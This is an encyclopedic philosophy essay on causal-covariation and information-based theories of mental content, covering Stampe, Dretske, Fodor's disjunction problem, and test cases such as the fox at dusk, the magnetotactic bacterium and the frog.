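# Causal covariation and asymmetric-dependence theories of mental content

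## What a theory of mental content must explain

Thoughts are about things. Someone can think about dogs in general, or about one dog that ran away last summer, and philosophers call what a thought is about its *content*. If thinking goes on in the brain, then some physical state of the brain, such as a pattern of neural firing, must be about dogs too. It is not obvious how it could be, since a full description of the pattern's electrochemistry would contain nothing about dogs. According to causal theories of mental content, the pattern is about dogs because of the way it depends on dogs, so the explanation lies partly outside the brain.

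Philosophers worked out the best-known versions of these theories between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske did much of the early work at the University of Wisconsin. Jerry Fodor, then at MIT, first criticized their work and soon developed a rival theory. No version has won general acceptance. Four decades after Stampe's 1977 paper, Shea wrote in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that there was still no widely accepted theory of how mental representations get their meaning.

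The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing. Researchers have proposed single neurons, the activity of populations of neurons and synchronised firing as vehicles, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Philosophers usually write "X", in quotation marks, for a vehicle, and call each occurrence of it a *token* of "X". In the standard example, "X" is whatever firing pattern goes with thinking of dogs. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, distinguishes what makes a state a representation from what gives it its particular content. Causal theorists have mostly assumed that "X" represents something and have asked why it represents dogs.

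Fodor argued that psychology needs mental content because our best explanations of behaviour depend on it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* sets out. Physics determines how neurons fire, whatever they are about, but we explain John's trip to the store by saying that he wants milk and believes the store has some. Fodor expected a mature psychology to keep states like these, which are about things, can be true or false, and cause what people do. If the store has run out of milk, John still goes for the same reason, so his belief must keep its content when it is false.

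### Meaning that can be false

Many physical things carry a kind of meaning without any mind behind them, as when spots mean measles or smoke means fire. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this *natural* meaning and distinguished it from *non-natural* meaning, such as that of three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full. It is contradictory to say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", but one can consistently say that the rings mean the bus is full and that the conductor is mistaken because there are seats left. Grice found other differences too, including that the conductor meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

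Smoke has meaning in the same way as the spots. In an ordinary forest, smoke occurs only where there is fire, which makes it an *indicator* of fire. If a theatrical smoke machine is running among the trees, its smoke does not mean fire in this sense, but the smoke is not mistaken. Thoughts, like the bell, can be wrong. Someone can believe that there is a dog in the garden when there is only a fox. This is *misrepresentation*, in which the vehicle occurs but its content does not hold.

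Thoughts differ from the bell in how they get their meaning. The bell means what it does because the bus company and its passengers have an arrangement, and the sign "%" and a red octagon at a road junction also depend on convention. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, call this *derived* meaning and explain that causal theorists take the meaning of thoughts to be *underived*. People could think about percentages before anyone agreed on a sign for them. Minds also seem to have evolved before systems of communication did, and infants appear to represent a good deal before they can speak, which counts against deriving the meaning of thoughts from public language. So thoughts can be false, as the bell can, but like smoke they don't owe their meaning to convention. A causal theorist starts from the sort of meaning smoke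 has and must explain how meaning that allows for error can arise from it.

### An account without semantic notions

The theorist must also get there without help from the notion under explanation. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave the requirement a form that later writers have kept. A theory should fill in the blank in

> "R represents S" is true if and only if C,

where C is a condition stated with no semantic or intentional vocabulary. That rules out words such as "means", "refers" and "true", and also "believes" and "intends", since beliefs and intentions have contents themselves. Grice's own theory of speakers' meaning shows what the rule excludes. For Grice, a person means something by an utterance if he or she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that very intention. This may be right about utterances. It is no use for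 explaining thought, because the speaker's intention is a mental state with a content, and the question simply comes round again.

Fodor insisted on this restriction because he thought physics will never list aboutness among the basic properties of things, so "if aboutness is real, it must be really something else." In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian doubts that anyone has shown this, and asks why a property must depend on those that physics recognises in order to be real. But Boghossian agrees that those who accept Fodor's view need a theory of content. They hold that some arrangement of molecules guarantees that a person believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell, and without such a theory that guarantee is a complete mystery.

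A theory of content can avoid semantic words and still explain nothing, as Robert Cummins shows in the chapter *Covariance II* of *Meaning and Mental Representation*. Suppose a cat once produced the vehicle for cats through some mechanism M. A theory could then define the right conditions as those in which M would again turn a cat into that vehicle. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the imaginary heat fluid, as the stuff that increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. Fodor had called the rule about vocabulary a minimum, and Cummins's example suggests that it is no more than that. A theory of content can be thought of as a procedure for deriving a content from physical and causal facts, and the person running it must not look up the answer beforehand.

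### Why causes rather than resemblance

The older candidate for C was resemblance. Hume held that simple ideas are copies of the impressions they derive from and "exactly represent" them (quoted in The Brains Blog's *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas*). One problem is that resemblance is symmetric. A picture of a dog resembles the dog and the dog resembles the picture, but the dog does not represent the picture.

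Stampe (1977) found a more telling difficulty, which Adams and Aizawa retell. A photograph of Judy looks exactly as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is still a photograph of Judy. It would be one even if it had come out badly and looked like neither of them. It is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera and played the right part in producing the picture.

Fodor explained why causation looks like a better basis for a theory of content than resemblance. Causation is as natural as any relation, so a theory can appeal to it without using semantic or intentional terms. Unlike resemblance, it is not symmetric. It also picks out individuals, since even if two tigers are exactly alike, only one of them left a given set of prints.

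The lens, the flash and the finger on the shutter also helped cause the photograph, but it is not a picture of any of them. The difficulty is saying which part of the causal history is "the right part". A photograph is also of one person, whereas "X" is about dogs in general, so a theory of "X" must also account for kinds. Causal theorists differ on this. Stampe worked with causal relations between individuals, Fodor with laws that connect properties, and Dretske with a notion of information. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, argues for bringing back resemblance on the ground that nothing else explains how the content of a mental state could affect behaviour.

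### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory is that "X" means whatever causes it. Fodor called this the crude causal theory. In Cummins's slightly more careful version, each token of a symbol denotes its cause, and the symbol itself expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. So if dogs reliably cause tokens of "X", then "X" means dog.

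Nobody defends the theory in this form, because it leaves no room for error. A cause has to exist to have effects. So if a token's content is whatever caused it, that content holds every time the token occurs, and every thought is true. The crude theory yields only what Grice called natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire.

A causal theory of content cannot explain error simply by letting a symbol's usual cause fix its content and counting tokens with other causes as mistakes. Suppose that dogs cause ninety-five out of a hundred tokens of "X" in a person's brain, and foxes in poor light cause the other five. If "X" means *dog*, the five are false, and Fodor calls them "wild" tokens. But the condition *dog or fox in poor light* accounts for all hundred tokens. If a symbol means whatever it correlates with best, "X" means this disjunction rather than *dog*, and the five tokens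 are true. This is the *disjunction problem*, and its best-known formulation is in Fodor's 1984 paper. To solve it, a causal theory needs a reason for preferring *dog* other than that "X" means dog.

Cummins raises two objections to the reply that foxes are not *reliable* causes of "X". First, a fox does reliably cause "X" if the occasion is described in enough detail, including the distance, light and angle. Second, some mistakes are systematic. If a person always takes shrews for mice, shrews cause that person's mental representation of mice with perfect regularity, even though the person is mistaken each time.

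The crude theory also faces the opposite problem. Most dogs never cause a token of "X" in a given person, because that person never meets them. Theorists must therefore explain why "X" means all dogs and not just the ones that cause it, or just the dogs on one street. They want to say that any dog *would* cause "X" if it had a fair chance, but must then define a fair chance without assuming that the person attends to the dog and recognises it as a dog. Cummins and Fodor both thought this problem harder than the disjunction problem, which has had most of the attention.

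### Four test cases

Adams and Aizawa collected the standard objections, which appear in many versions across the literature, into a small set of cases. In each case, "X" is by stipulation someone's mental symbol for dogs.

| Case | What sets off "X" | The answer a theory should give |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | A fox, far off or in poor light | "X" means dog, and the thinker has made a mistake |
| Electrode | A microelectrode in the brain, a dose of LSD, a tumour | "X" means dog; electrodes and drugs form no part of its content |
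| Fido | The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" | "X" means dog, and the thinker has made no mistake |
| Retinal image | A dog, by way of the image it casts on the retina | "X" means the dog and not the image, and the thinker has made no mistake |

The desired content is the same in every case, but the cases go wrong for different reasons, and a device that handles one may not help with another. The Fido case shows that the disjunction problem is wider than the problem of error. As Adams and Aizawa's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, a person who hears the question and thinks of dogs has no false belief, yet the question caused the thought and must stay out of its content. Boghossian makes the same point with a thought about platypuses that leads someone to think about cows. Thoughts regularly cause other thoughts in people whose brains are working perfectly,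 so a theory that describes conditions free of error must still exclude these thoughts as causes. The electrode case is different because the current bypasses both the senses and any train of thought. The retinal image is a link in the chain by which the dog produces "X", not a rival to the dog, so it raises a separate problem, the *distality problem*.

Stampe's proposal can be tested against these cases. The rings in a tree stump give the tree's age only if the weather has been normal, since a bad enough year may add no ring. Perhaps, then, only causes that operate under normal conditions determine content. For "X", normal conditions would include decent light, a reasonable distance and a brain unaffected by drugs or electrodes. This requirement excludes the fox at dusk, the microelectrode and the LSD. (Someone who takes foxes for dogs even at noon may not have a vehicle for dogs, only one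 for the dog family.) The requirement does not exclude the Fido case, because hearing a question is normal. Nor does it exclude the retinal image, because seeing a dog involves one in good light as well as bad.

Even the two successes are doubtful. Fodor asked why "X", on this proposal, should mean *dog* rather than *dog in good light*, and why, if it means *dog* when the light is good, it should still mean *dog* after dark. The deeper worry is what determines which conditions are normal. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with air temperature if body temperature is fixed, and with body temperature if air temperature is fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one of these the thing it represents and the other a background condition. A thermometer clearly represents air temperature, but only because its function is to measure it. Several theorists, including Dretske, went on to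 look for functions of that kind in the brain.

The right-hand column of the table records ordinary judgements about what the thinker has in mind. A theorist might reject some of these judgements rather than count them against a theory. Fodor was willing to do so in 1984, when he accepted that a workable causal theory would allow no misrepresentation in normal circumstances and said that the theory was worth having anyway. But a theory must allow for some error, because a state that cannot be false is not a belief.

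The same question arises about what people want. Theories of content are supposed to cover desires and hopes as well as beliefs, and most theorists recognise an *imperative* kind of content, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as serving to get its recipient to bring that content about. Some proposals for specifying human values to an AI would infer a *utility function* from a person's brain, that is, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person prefers them. Its terms would be brain variables like "X", and someone would have to say what each one stands for in the world. Suppose the function gives a high score to whatever "X" stands for. If that is dogs, the person wants dogs. If it is *dog or fox in poor light*, a fox at dusk would also score highly. If it is the retinal image, a sufficiently good image on a screen would be enough. If it includes electrode stimulation,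 the easiest way to get a high score would be to stimulate the person's brain with electrodes.

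## Dretske's first theory: content as information

Smoke and spots have natural meaning, which cannot be false. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske gave a precise account of natural meaning, which he called information, and tried to explain belief in terms of it. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he described information, which existed before there was anyone to interpret it, as "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

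He started from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a channel transmits. A fair die can land in six equally likely ways, so one throw generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. But Shannon's theory is concerned with amounts, averaged over all the signals a channel might transmit. One can average the number of bits in two messages, but there is no average of the news that someone's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that her daughter is getting married. Dretske wanted to know *what* information a single signal carries. His definition uses the conditional probabilities that Shannon's theory already presupposes:

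> A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given the reading, it is certain that there is. Under the second half of the definition, a signal does not inform anyone of what *k* already settles. The information a signal carries can depend heavily on *k*. Suppose I already know that your knight can be on only one of two squares, because your own pieces occupy the others it could have reached. If I then learn that it is not on one of the two, the signal also carries the information that it is on the other. In the dog example, *r* is a token of "X", *s* is the animal in front of the person, and *F* is the property of being a dog.

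These probabilities must reflect more than frequencies. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, emphasises that Dretske requires a law of nature or a principle of logic behind even a perfect correlation. If two unconnected telephones always happened to ring together, neither ring would carry information about the other. My thermometer carries information about the temperature of my room because it would not read 72°F unless my room were at 72°F. It carries none about your room, even if your room is equally warm. Information is therefore selective, as beliefs are. If all spheres happened to be plastic, a neural state could carry the information that something was a sphere without carrying the information that it was plastic.

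### Why the probability must be 1

Dretske requires certainty partly because he thinks pieces of information should combine. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is brown. The probability that it is a brown dog could then be as low as 0.82, so the signal could carry the information that it is a dog and the information that it is brown, but not the information that it is a brown dog.

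It should also be true that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Dretske calls this the *xerox principle*, since a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. With a threshold of 0.9 the principle fails. Two links of 0.91 each meet the threshold, but the probability between the ends of the chain can be only 0.83, and with ten such links it can be 0.39. This matters for a brain, because information about a dog reaches "X" through light, the retina and a series of nerve cells.

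The remaining reason concerns knowledge, which Dretske defines as belief caused by information. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know, just from the contents of the bag, that the ball is red. Nor can you know that your ticket will lose a fair lottery, even one with a million tickets. Dretske concludes that any probability threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge.

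The philosopher of science Patrick Suppes disagreed with the arguments about combining and copying. In *Probability and information*, he replied that we do trust a conclusion less when it depends on many uncertain premises, and that copies do get worse. A theory of information should allow for this decay. Every Geiger counter gives some false alarms and misses some particles, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveys no information.

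Suppes seems right about the ordinary notion of information. Dretske's argument from knowledge is harder to resist, but it has the least to do with content. A person can think about dogs, or believe that there is one in the garden, without knowing that there is. So a theorist who wants only an account of content could accept less than certainty, as some later theorists do. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, for example, Heemskerk (2024) looks for the item that shares the most mutual information with a representation.

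### Holding the channel fixed

An obvious objection is that hardly anything has a probability of exactly 1. The spring in a voltmeter might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might interfere with it. If all these possibilities count, the needle carries no information about the voltage. Dretske replies that nobody counts them all. We call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air molecules, because molecules do not matter when we ask whether a refrigerator is empty. Similarly, we measure how the needle varies with the voltage while treating the spring and the leads as fixed. Dretske calls these fixed circumstances *channel conditions* and sets the probability of their failing at 0. He treats perception the same way. A normal adult watching a football game could, in some sense, be hallucinating all of it, but that possibility does not affect what information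 the adult's eyes deliver.

This lets Dretske treat an electrode in the brain like a broken spring, so the mere possibility of one does not stop "X" from carrying information about dogs. If someone does switch on an electrode, the channel conditions fail and the resulting token of "X" carries no information that there is a dog. It does not carry false information either, because information cannot be false. The definition alone therefore keeps electrodes out of the content of "X", but it does not imply that the person with the electrode is mistaken.

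Dretske cannot set the fox aside as well merely because foxes are rare. In one of his examples, Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who hardly ever comes home early. Someone who sees a boy come through the door in the afternoon still lacks the information that it is Jimmy, as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility. There is at least as much reason to count a fox as relevant when it actually turns up and triggers "X". Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what we take as fixed, and he thinks our concept of knowledge contains the same element. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates his definition into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to make the role of channel conditions and relevant alternatives explicit. Such a formal system can show what follows from a choice of alternatives, but it doesn't determine which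 alternatives to choose.

Channel conditions also leave out a kind of error that Suppes thought fundamental. Dretske says that a boiler attendant who looks at the pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answers that the attendant knows at most the reading. Since the eighteenth century, physicists have had a theory of the errors that remain after they have dealt with every source they can identify, and they report measurements with a margin for these errors. Channel conditions can require that a spring stay fixed, but they can't rule out errors with no identifiable source. If such errors sometimes make "X" fire when no dog is present, the probability of a dog given "X" stays below 1 however carefully one describes the channel.

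### One content out of many

If the probability is 1, though, the signal carries too much information. A signal that carries the information that something is a dog also carries the information that it is a mammal, that it is not a fox, and that it is either a dog or a fox. Similarly, the sound that tells you the doorbell is ringing also tells you that someone is pressing the button, if a law of nature makes the one depend on the other. Dretske describes the further information as *nested* in the first. But a small child can believe that something is a dog without having any idea what a mammal is.

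To pick out one content, Dretske distinguishes two ways of carrying information. A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in *digital* form if all the other information it carries about *s* is nested in *s*'s being *F*, and in *analog* form if it also carries more specific information about *s*. Dretske (1981) illustrates the distinction with a cup of coffee, in a part of the book reprinted as *Sensation and Perception*. The statement "The cup has coffee in it" conveys that fact digitally. A photograph conveys it in analog form, because it cannot show the coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and the shape of the cup.

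Dretske then describes a device for teaching people when to change gear. A speedometer registers any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones. The third tone sounds whenever the speed is between 25 and 49. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries about 6.65 bits, but the third tone carries only 2, since it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. The converter discards information, such as the difference between 32 and 43 miles per hour, and so puts different speeds into one class. Dretske thinks recognising a dog involves the same kind of loss. Visual experience carries information about the dog's colour, size and position, while "X" keeps only the information that it is a dog.

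Dretske cites an experiment by George Sperling as evidence that experience holds more information than we extract from it. Sperling showed people at least nine letters for 50 milliseconds. They could name only three or four, but a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone could determine which ones they named. So information about the other letters must still have been available. For Dretske, a child who learns to recognise daffodils needs to learn to extract one piece of the information she already gets from the flowers. She does not need to get more information, since her eyesight may already be better than her teacher's.

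The *semantic content* of a state is the information it carries digitally, or, in Slater's phrase, the outermost "shell" of its information. Dretske adds that the state is a belief only if this content helps to control what the system does. The definition of semantic content separates *dog* from *mammal*, because *mammal* is nested in *dog* but not the reverse. If a law makes two properties inseparable, as with being water and being H₂O, each is nested in the other. Dretske then has to distinguish the beliefs by their parts, since only the belief that something is H₂O is built from concepts of hydrogen and oxygen. The definition of digital form also compares only pieces of information about the same *s*. It does not settle whether *s* is the dog or the image on the retina, so it does not solve the distality problem.

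### A thousand encounters

To find the content of "X", the theory now has us fix the channel conditions, list everything that is certain given "X" and was not certain before, and take the most specific item on the list. Suppose someone has 1,000 encounters with things that might trigger "X". We can treat the proportions in these encounters as the lawful probabilities that Dretske's definition requires.

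| What the person meets | Encounters | "X" fires | "X" does not fire |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Fox | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Anything else | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

When "X" fires, the probability of a dog rises from 0.3 to 285/300, or 0.95. Because this is less than 1, "X" does not carry the information that there is a dog. The probability of a dog or a fox rises from 0.4 to 1, so *dog or fox* is the most specific information that "X" carries among the categories in the table. If all 15 foxes were in poor light, a finer table would give *dog or fox in poor light*. Either way, all 300 tokens of "X" are true, and the person has never misidentified an animal as a dog.

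Better eyesight would not solve the problem of explaining mistakes. If only one fox set off "X" instead of 15, the probability of a dog would be 285/286, or about 0.997, and the procedure would still return *dog or fox*. If no foxes did, it would return *dog*, but there would be no mistakes left to explain. The 15 dogs that failed to set off "X" do not affect the result, because the definition concerns the probability of a dog given "X", not the probability of "X" given a dog. So "X" can mean *dog* even if some dogs fail to set it off, but not if a single fox does, and such false alarms are the cases of misrepresentation that the theory was supposed to explain.

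### The learning period

To explain how beliefs can be false when, as he saw, information cannot be, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content while a person is learning a concept. He compares such states to the ink on a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water in a certain place, even if the map-maker has made a mistake, because its job is to carry that information. People assign the ink its job, but Dretske thinks that neural states acquire theirs through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and tells her when she is right, until some structure in her brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Dretske calls it "a miracle" that children manage this. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", her belief is false because the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

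Now suppose the 1,000 encounters took place after lessons of this kind, in which the teacher showed the child dogs at close range and in good light until "X" fired only when there was a dog. The probability of a dog given "X" was then 1, so "X" acquired the content *dog*. It keeps that content after the lessons, although the probability has dropped to 0.95. The theory therefore correctly counts the 285 tokens caused by dogs as true and the 15 caused by foxes as false.

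The Fido case fits less well. As Slater notes, Dretske is discussing beliefs about a particular object that causes the token, whereas the question about Fido can make a child think of dogs when nothing doglike is in front of her. If such a question sets off "X" during the lessons, the probability of a dog given "X" falls below 1 and the lessons have not fixed the content *dog*. If the question sets off "X" after the lessons, nothing in the theory distinguishes that token from one caused by a fox, although the child has not made a mistake.

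Fodor raised three objections to the learning period in 1984. The first is that there is no definite moment when a person stops learning a symbol and starts using it in earnest, yet the theory needs one to separate true tokens from false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of children learning words, who mix correct and incorrect uses for a long time. The second objection is that, under the theory, only learned symbols could be false, so a creature could not be born with a false belief.

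Fodor thought his third objection was the decisive one. If the lessons end on a Friday and the child sees a fox at dusk on Saturday, which sets off "X", Dretske wants to call this a mistake. But the same fox at dusk on Thursday would have set off "X" too. Dretske's notion of information depends on what would happen as well as what does happen, so the fox she might have met during the lessons counts. The lessons therefore linked "X" to *dog or fox in poor light* all along, and the token on Saturday is true.

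### What Dretske could reply

The objection about the end of learning is the least serious. Many useful distinctions have vague boundaries, and an adult who mistakes a fox for a dog learned what dogs are long ago. A theory that left the content of a toddler's tokens unclear could still determine the content of the adult's. Fodor doubted that a rough boundary could support a distinction as sharp as that between true and false, but some of a toddler's thoughts may have no definite content. For innate symbols, Dretske could appeal to evolution instead of teaching. Slater quotes a passage from the 1981 book in which Dretske asks what information natural selection designed an innate structure to carry.

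Dretske might answer Fodor's third objection differently, by saying that only the actual history counts. The child met no fox on Thursday, so no fox helped to form "X". The book supports this answer, since Slater reports that it makes content depend on the information that was "instrumental in the formation of the structure". But if we look only at what happened in the lessons, every token of "X" came from a dog in good light at close range. Dretske's rule selects the most specific information, so "X" would mean *dog in good light at close range* rather than *dog*, and the child would be wrong every time she applied it to a dog at dusk. To avoid this, Dretske has to say that a dog at dusk would also have set off "X" during the lessons, but the same is true of the fox.

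He also uses counterfactuals to answer a different objection. Everything that a child learns to call water contains oxygen atoms, so why doesn't she acquire the concept of oxygen instead? Dretske answers that we could test her with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. She would not respond to them, which shows that she had become sensitive to water rather than oxygen. This is a good answer, but the same test with a fox at dusk would show that she had become sensitive to some foxes. Fodor points out that Dretske accepts this kind of result elsewhere. Dretske imagines a planet with both H₂O and a different liquid, XYZ, that would produce the same response. He says that a learner there who has met only XYZ acquires a concept of *H₂O or XYZ*.

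A better reply would use channel conditions. The teacher kept the light good, so Dretske could treat good light as fixed when working out what information "X" carried during the lessons. A fox at dusk on Thursday would then be no more relevant than a broken spring, and in good light a fox would not have set off "X". This reply handles the fox at dusk, but not an animal that fools the child in any light, as shrews fool someone who always takes them for mice. It also brings back Stampe's difficulties with normal conditions. Dretske has conceded that the choice of channel conditions is partly pragmatic. If that choice determines whether "X" means *dog* or *dog or fox in poor light*, then the content of "X" is partly pragmatic too, which is hard to accept in a theory meant to derive content from objective facts.

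Fodor considered one more reply on Dretske's behalf. The teacher would have corrected the child if she had said "dog" on seeing a fox during the lessons, but not if she had said it on seeing a dog. This separates dogs from foxes, but it makes the content of "X" depend on what the teacher intended to teach, and a theory of content may not appeal to intentions. Fodor thought Dretske would not want the reply either, because accepting it would mean abandoning his principle that correlations between symbols and the world determine content.

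That seems right about a human teacher, but it is less clear that correction always needs one. A child who tries to stroke a fox may get bitten, and the bite can change how she responds to foxes even if nobody meant to teach her anything. In his later theory, Dretske gives the consequences of a response a larger role by asking what function an indicator acquires when an animal learns to use it.

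## Dretske's second theory: indicators that acquire a function

A watch that has stopped at 1:37 is wrong about the time for most of the day, but Slater points out that it is wrong only relative to what its owner wants from it. A detective could read the same hands as a correct record of when the watch stopped. Instruments can fail at their functions, but people give them those functions. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske looked for functions that nobody had assigned, and so for "nature's way of making a mistake". He continued the search in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

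### How learning gives an indicator its function

Dretske kept most of his earlier definition of information, but he had to remove its reference to what the receiver already knows because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, knowledge is itself a state with content. In the revised version, an internal state C *indicates* a condition F if the probability of F is 1 whenever C occurs and the channel conditions hold. The link between C and F need not be a law of nature. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in Dretske's neighbourhood, but not in one where animals often press the buttons.

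Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains the rest of the account using the example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar delivers food. In this box, the bar works only while a light is on.

1. Before training, the rat already has a perceptual state C that indicates F, the light's being on. C does not yet make the rat press the bar.
2. The rat gets food when it presses the bar with the light on, and nothing when it presses with the light off. This conditioning turns C into a cause of M, the movement of pressing the bar. C comes to cause M *because* C indicates F. If C had occurred at random, pressing the bar in response to it would not have paid.
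3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and F becomes its content.
4. If C later occurs while the light is off, C has failed to perform its function, and the rat misrepresents the light as being on.

The last step relies on the fact that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, C keeps its content when it fails.

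Suppose that "X" indicates dogs in a child, and that she learns to hold out her hand when "X" occurs because dogs are friendly to her. "X" then acquires the function of indicating dogs. If a fox at dusk or an electrode later sets it off, the theory correctly implies that "X" still means *dog*, even though no dog is there. The question about Fido is a harder case. "X" has the right content there too, but because it occurs with no dog present, the theory seems to imply that merely thinking about dogs is a mistake.

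Fodor had objected to Dretske's 1981 appeal to a learning period that a fox at dusk would have set off "X" during the lessons too. Dretske can now reply that if no foxes live nearby, "X" does indicate dogs there, just as the doorbell indicates visitors. Stich shows the limits of this reply. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly finds it foul and learns to avoid monarchs. Viceroy butterflies look the same but, in Stich's example, do not taste bad. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but *monarch or viceroy* where viceroys are common. If a species of bird lives across a whole region, with viceroys plentiful at one end and thinning out to none at the other, the content of the birds' internal state must change somewhere along the way, but nothing determines where. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, it may be making a mistake or correctly representing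 a *monarch or viceroy*, and Stich sees no principled way to decide.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske wanted the theory to explain not only error but also how the content of a thought helps explain behavior. If the electrical properties of neurons explain why an arm goes up, it is hard to see what content could add. His answer distinguishes two kinds of cause, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does that because someone wired it to the heater, and that person's action is the *structuring cause*. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) is a computer. Moving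 the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske then argues that a piece of behaviour is the whole process in which C causes M, not just the bodily movement M. If someone else lifts my arm, it rises without my raising it. Neurophysiology explains how the light triggers C and how C moves the rat's paw. But C is connected to the paw because C indicated that the light was on. So when we say that the rat presses the bar because it believes that the light is on, we are giving a structuring cause. Dretske identifies the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form such links when a movement brings food.

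Ludwig objects that C has the function of indicating F only after conditioning has made it a cause of M, so its having that function cannot explain how it came to cause M. The explanation is that C indicated F earlier, when it had no content. Someone might reply that when we mention a belief's content we are pointing to this earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we should not then mention that fact directly. I think he is right that, in Dretske's theory, indication rather than content explains why C causes M.

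Ludwig's other main objection is that one belief can lead to many different actions. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, insult you back, plot your downfall, or do nothing, depending on my temper and my other beliefs. A history in which C came to cause M explains nothing about the occasions when C causes something else. Dretske could say that learning gives C a flexible role in combination with other states, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a role. This is a serious gap in a theory of human belief, since few human beliefs are tied to one movement as the rat's is. Still, both objections are mainly about explaining behaviour. C could have the function of indicating F, and so have F as its content, even if its having that content explained nothing.

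### The bacterium's magnet

That leaves the question of which function an indicator has. In 1986 Dretske considered bacteria that live in the sea, contain tiny magnets and cannot tolerate oxygen. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium whose magnet steers it north also swims down, into sediment with little oxygen. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. (Real magnetic bacteria are more varied than this, but the simple case is enough for the argument.)

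Someone can lure a northern bacterium to its death by holding a bar magnet above it. Moving a southern bacterium to northern waters also kills it, because it swims up towards the surface. Whether either bacterium has misrepresented anything depends on what its internal magnet is supposed to indicate.

| Function of the magnet: to indicate the direction of | Bar magnet held overhead | Southern bacterium moved north |
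|---|---|---|
| The surrounding magnetic field | No mistake | No mistake |
| The Earth's magnetic pole | Mistake | No mistake |
| Water low in oxygen | Mistake | Mistake |

Dretske could not find a reason to say that the bacterium's magnet had the function of indicating water low in oxygen rather than the direction of the magnetic field. The magnet helped the bacterium's ancestors find such water by lining up with the field, so if natural selection favoured it for indicating one, it also favoured it for indicating the other. He concluded that the bacterium was not a clear case of natural error, and that definite content requires an animal that can learn new ways to sense the same thing.

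Stich's rat suggests that learning alone does not determine what a state has the function of indicating. The experimenter turns on the light by closing a switch, which also closes a second switch that connects the bar to the food. So the rat's state C indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. C also indicates that the city's power grid is working, though nobody would say that is its function. But "pressing the bar will produce food" is a good candidate, since it describes what made the new link useful to the rat. Stich also gives a less artificial example. A dog's owner fumbles with the lock when he is drunk and beats the dog when he is drunk, so the dog hides in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The dog's state indicates a sound, a drunken man and a coming beating, and Stich finds nothing in the idea of a function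 that picks out one of them.

### What the frog sees

Philosophers' most discussed example is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor asked what natural selection had designed the frog's visual state to detect. If all the small, dark, moving things around the pond are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are equally useful. But snapping at a pellet flicked past the frog is a mistake only if the state's function is to detect flies.

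The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty, raised by the philosopher Karen Neander, that remains even if some of the small, dark, moving things are not flies. Natural selection favours a trait for a series of effects. A new form of haemoglobin in antelopes, for example, might increase their uptake of oxygen, which lets them live on higher ground, where they find better grass and so stay healthier. The frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which led the frog to catch them and then eat them. The fly's appearance and its food value both helped make it a good thing to detect.

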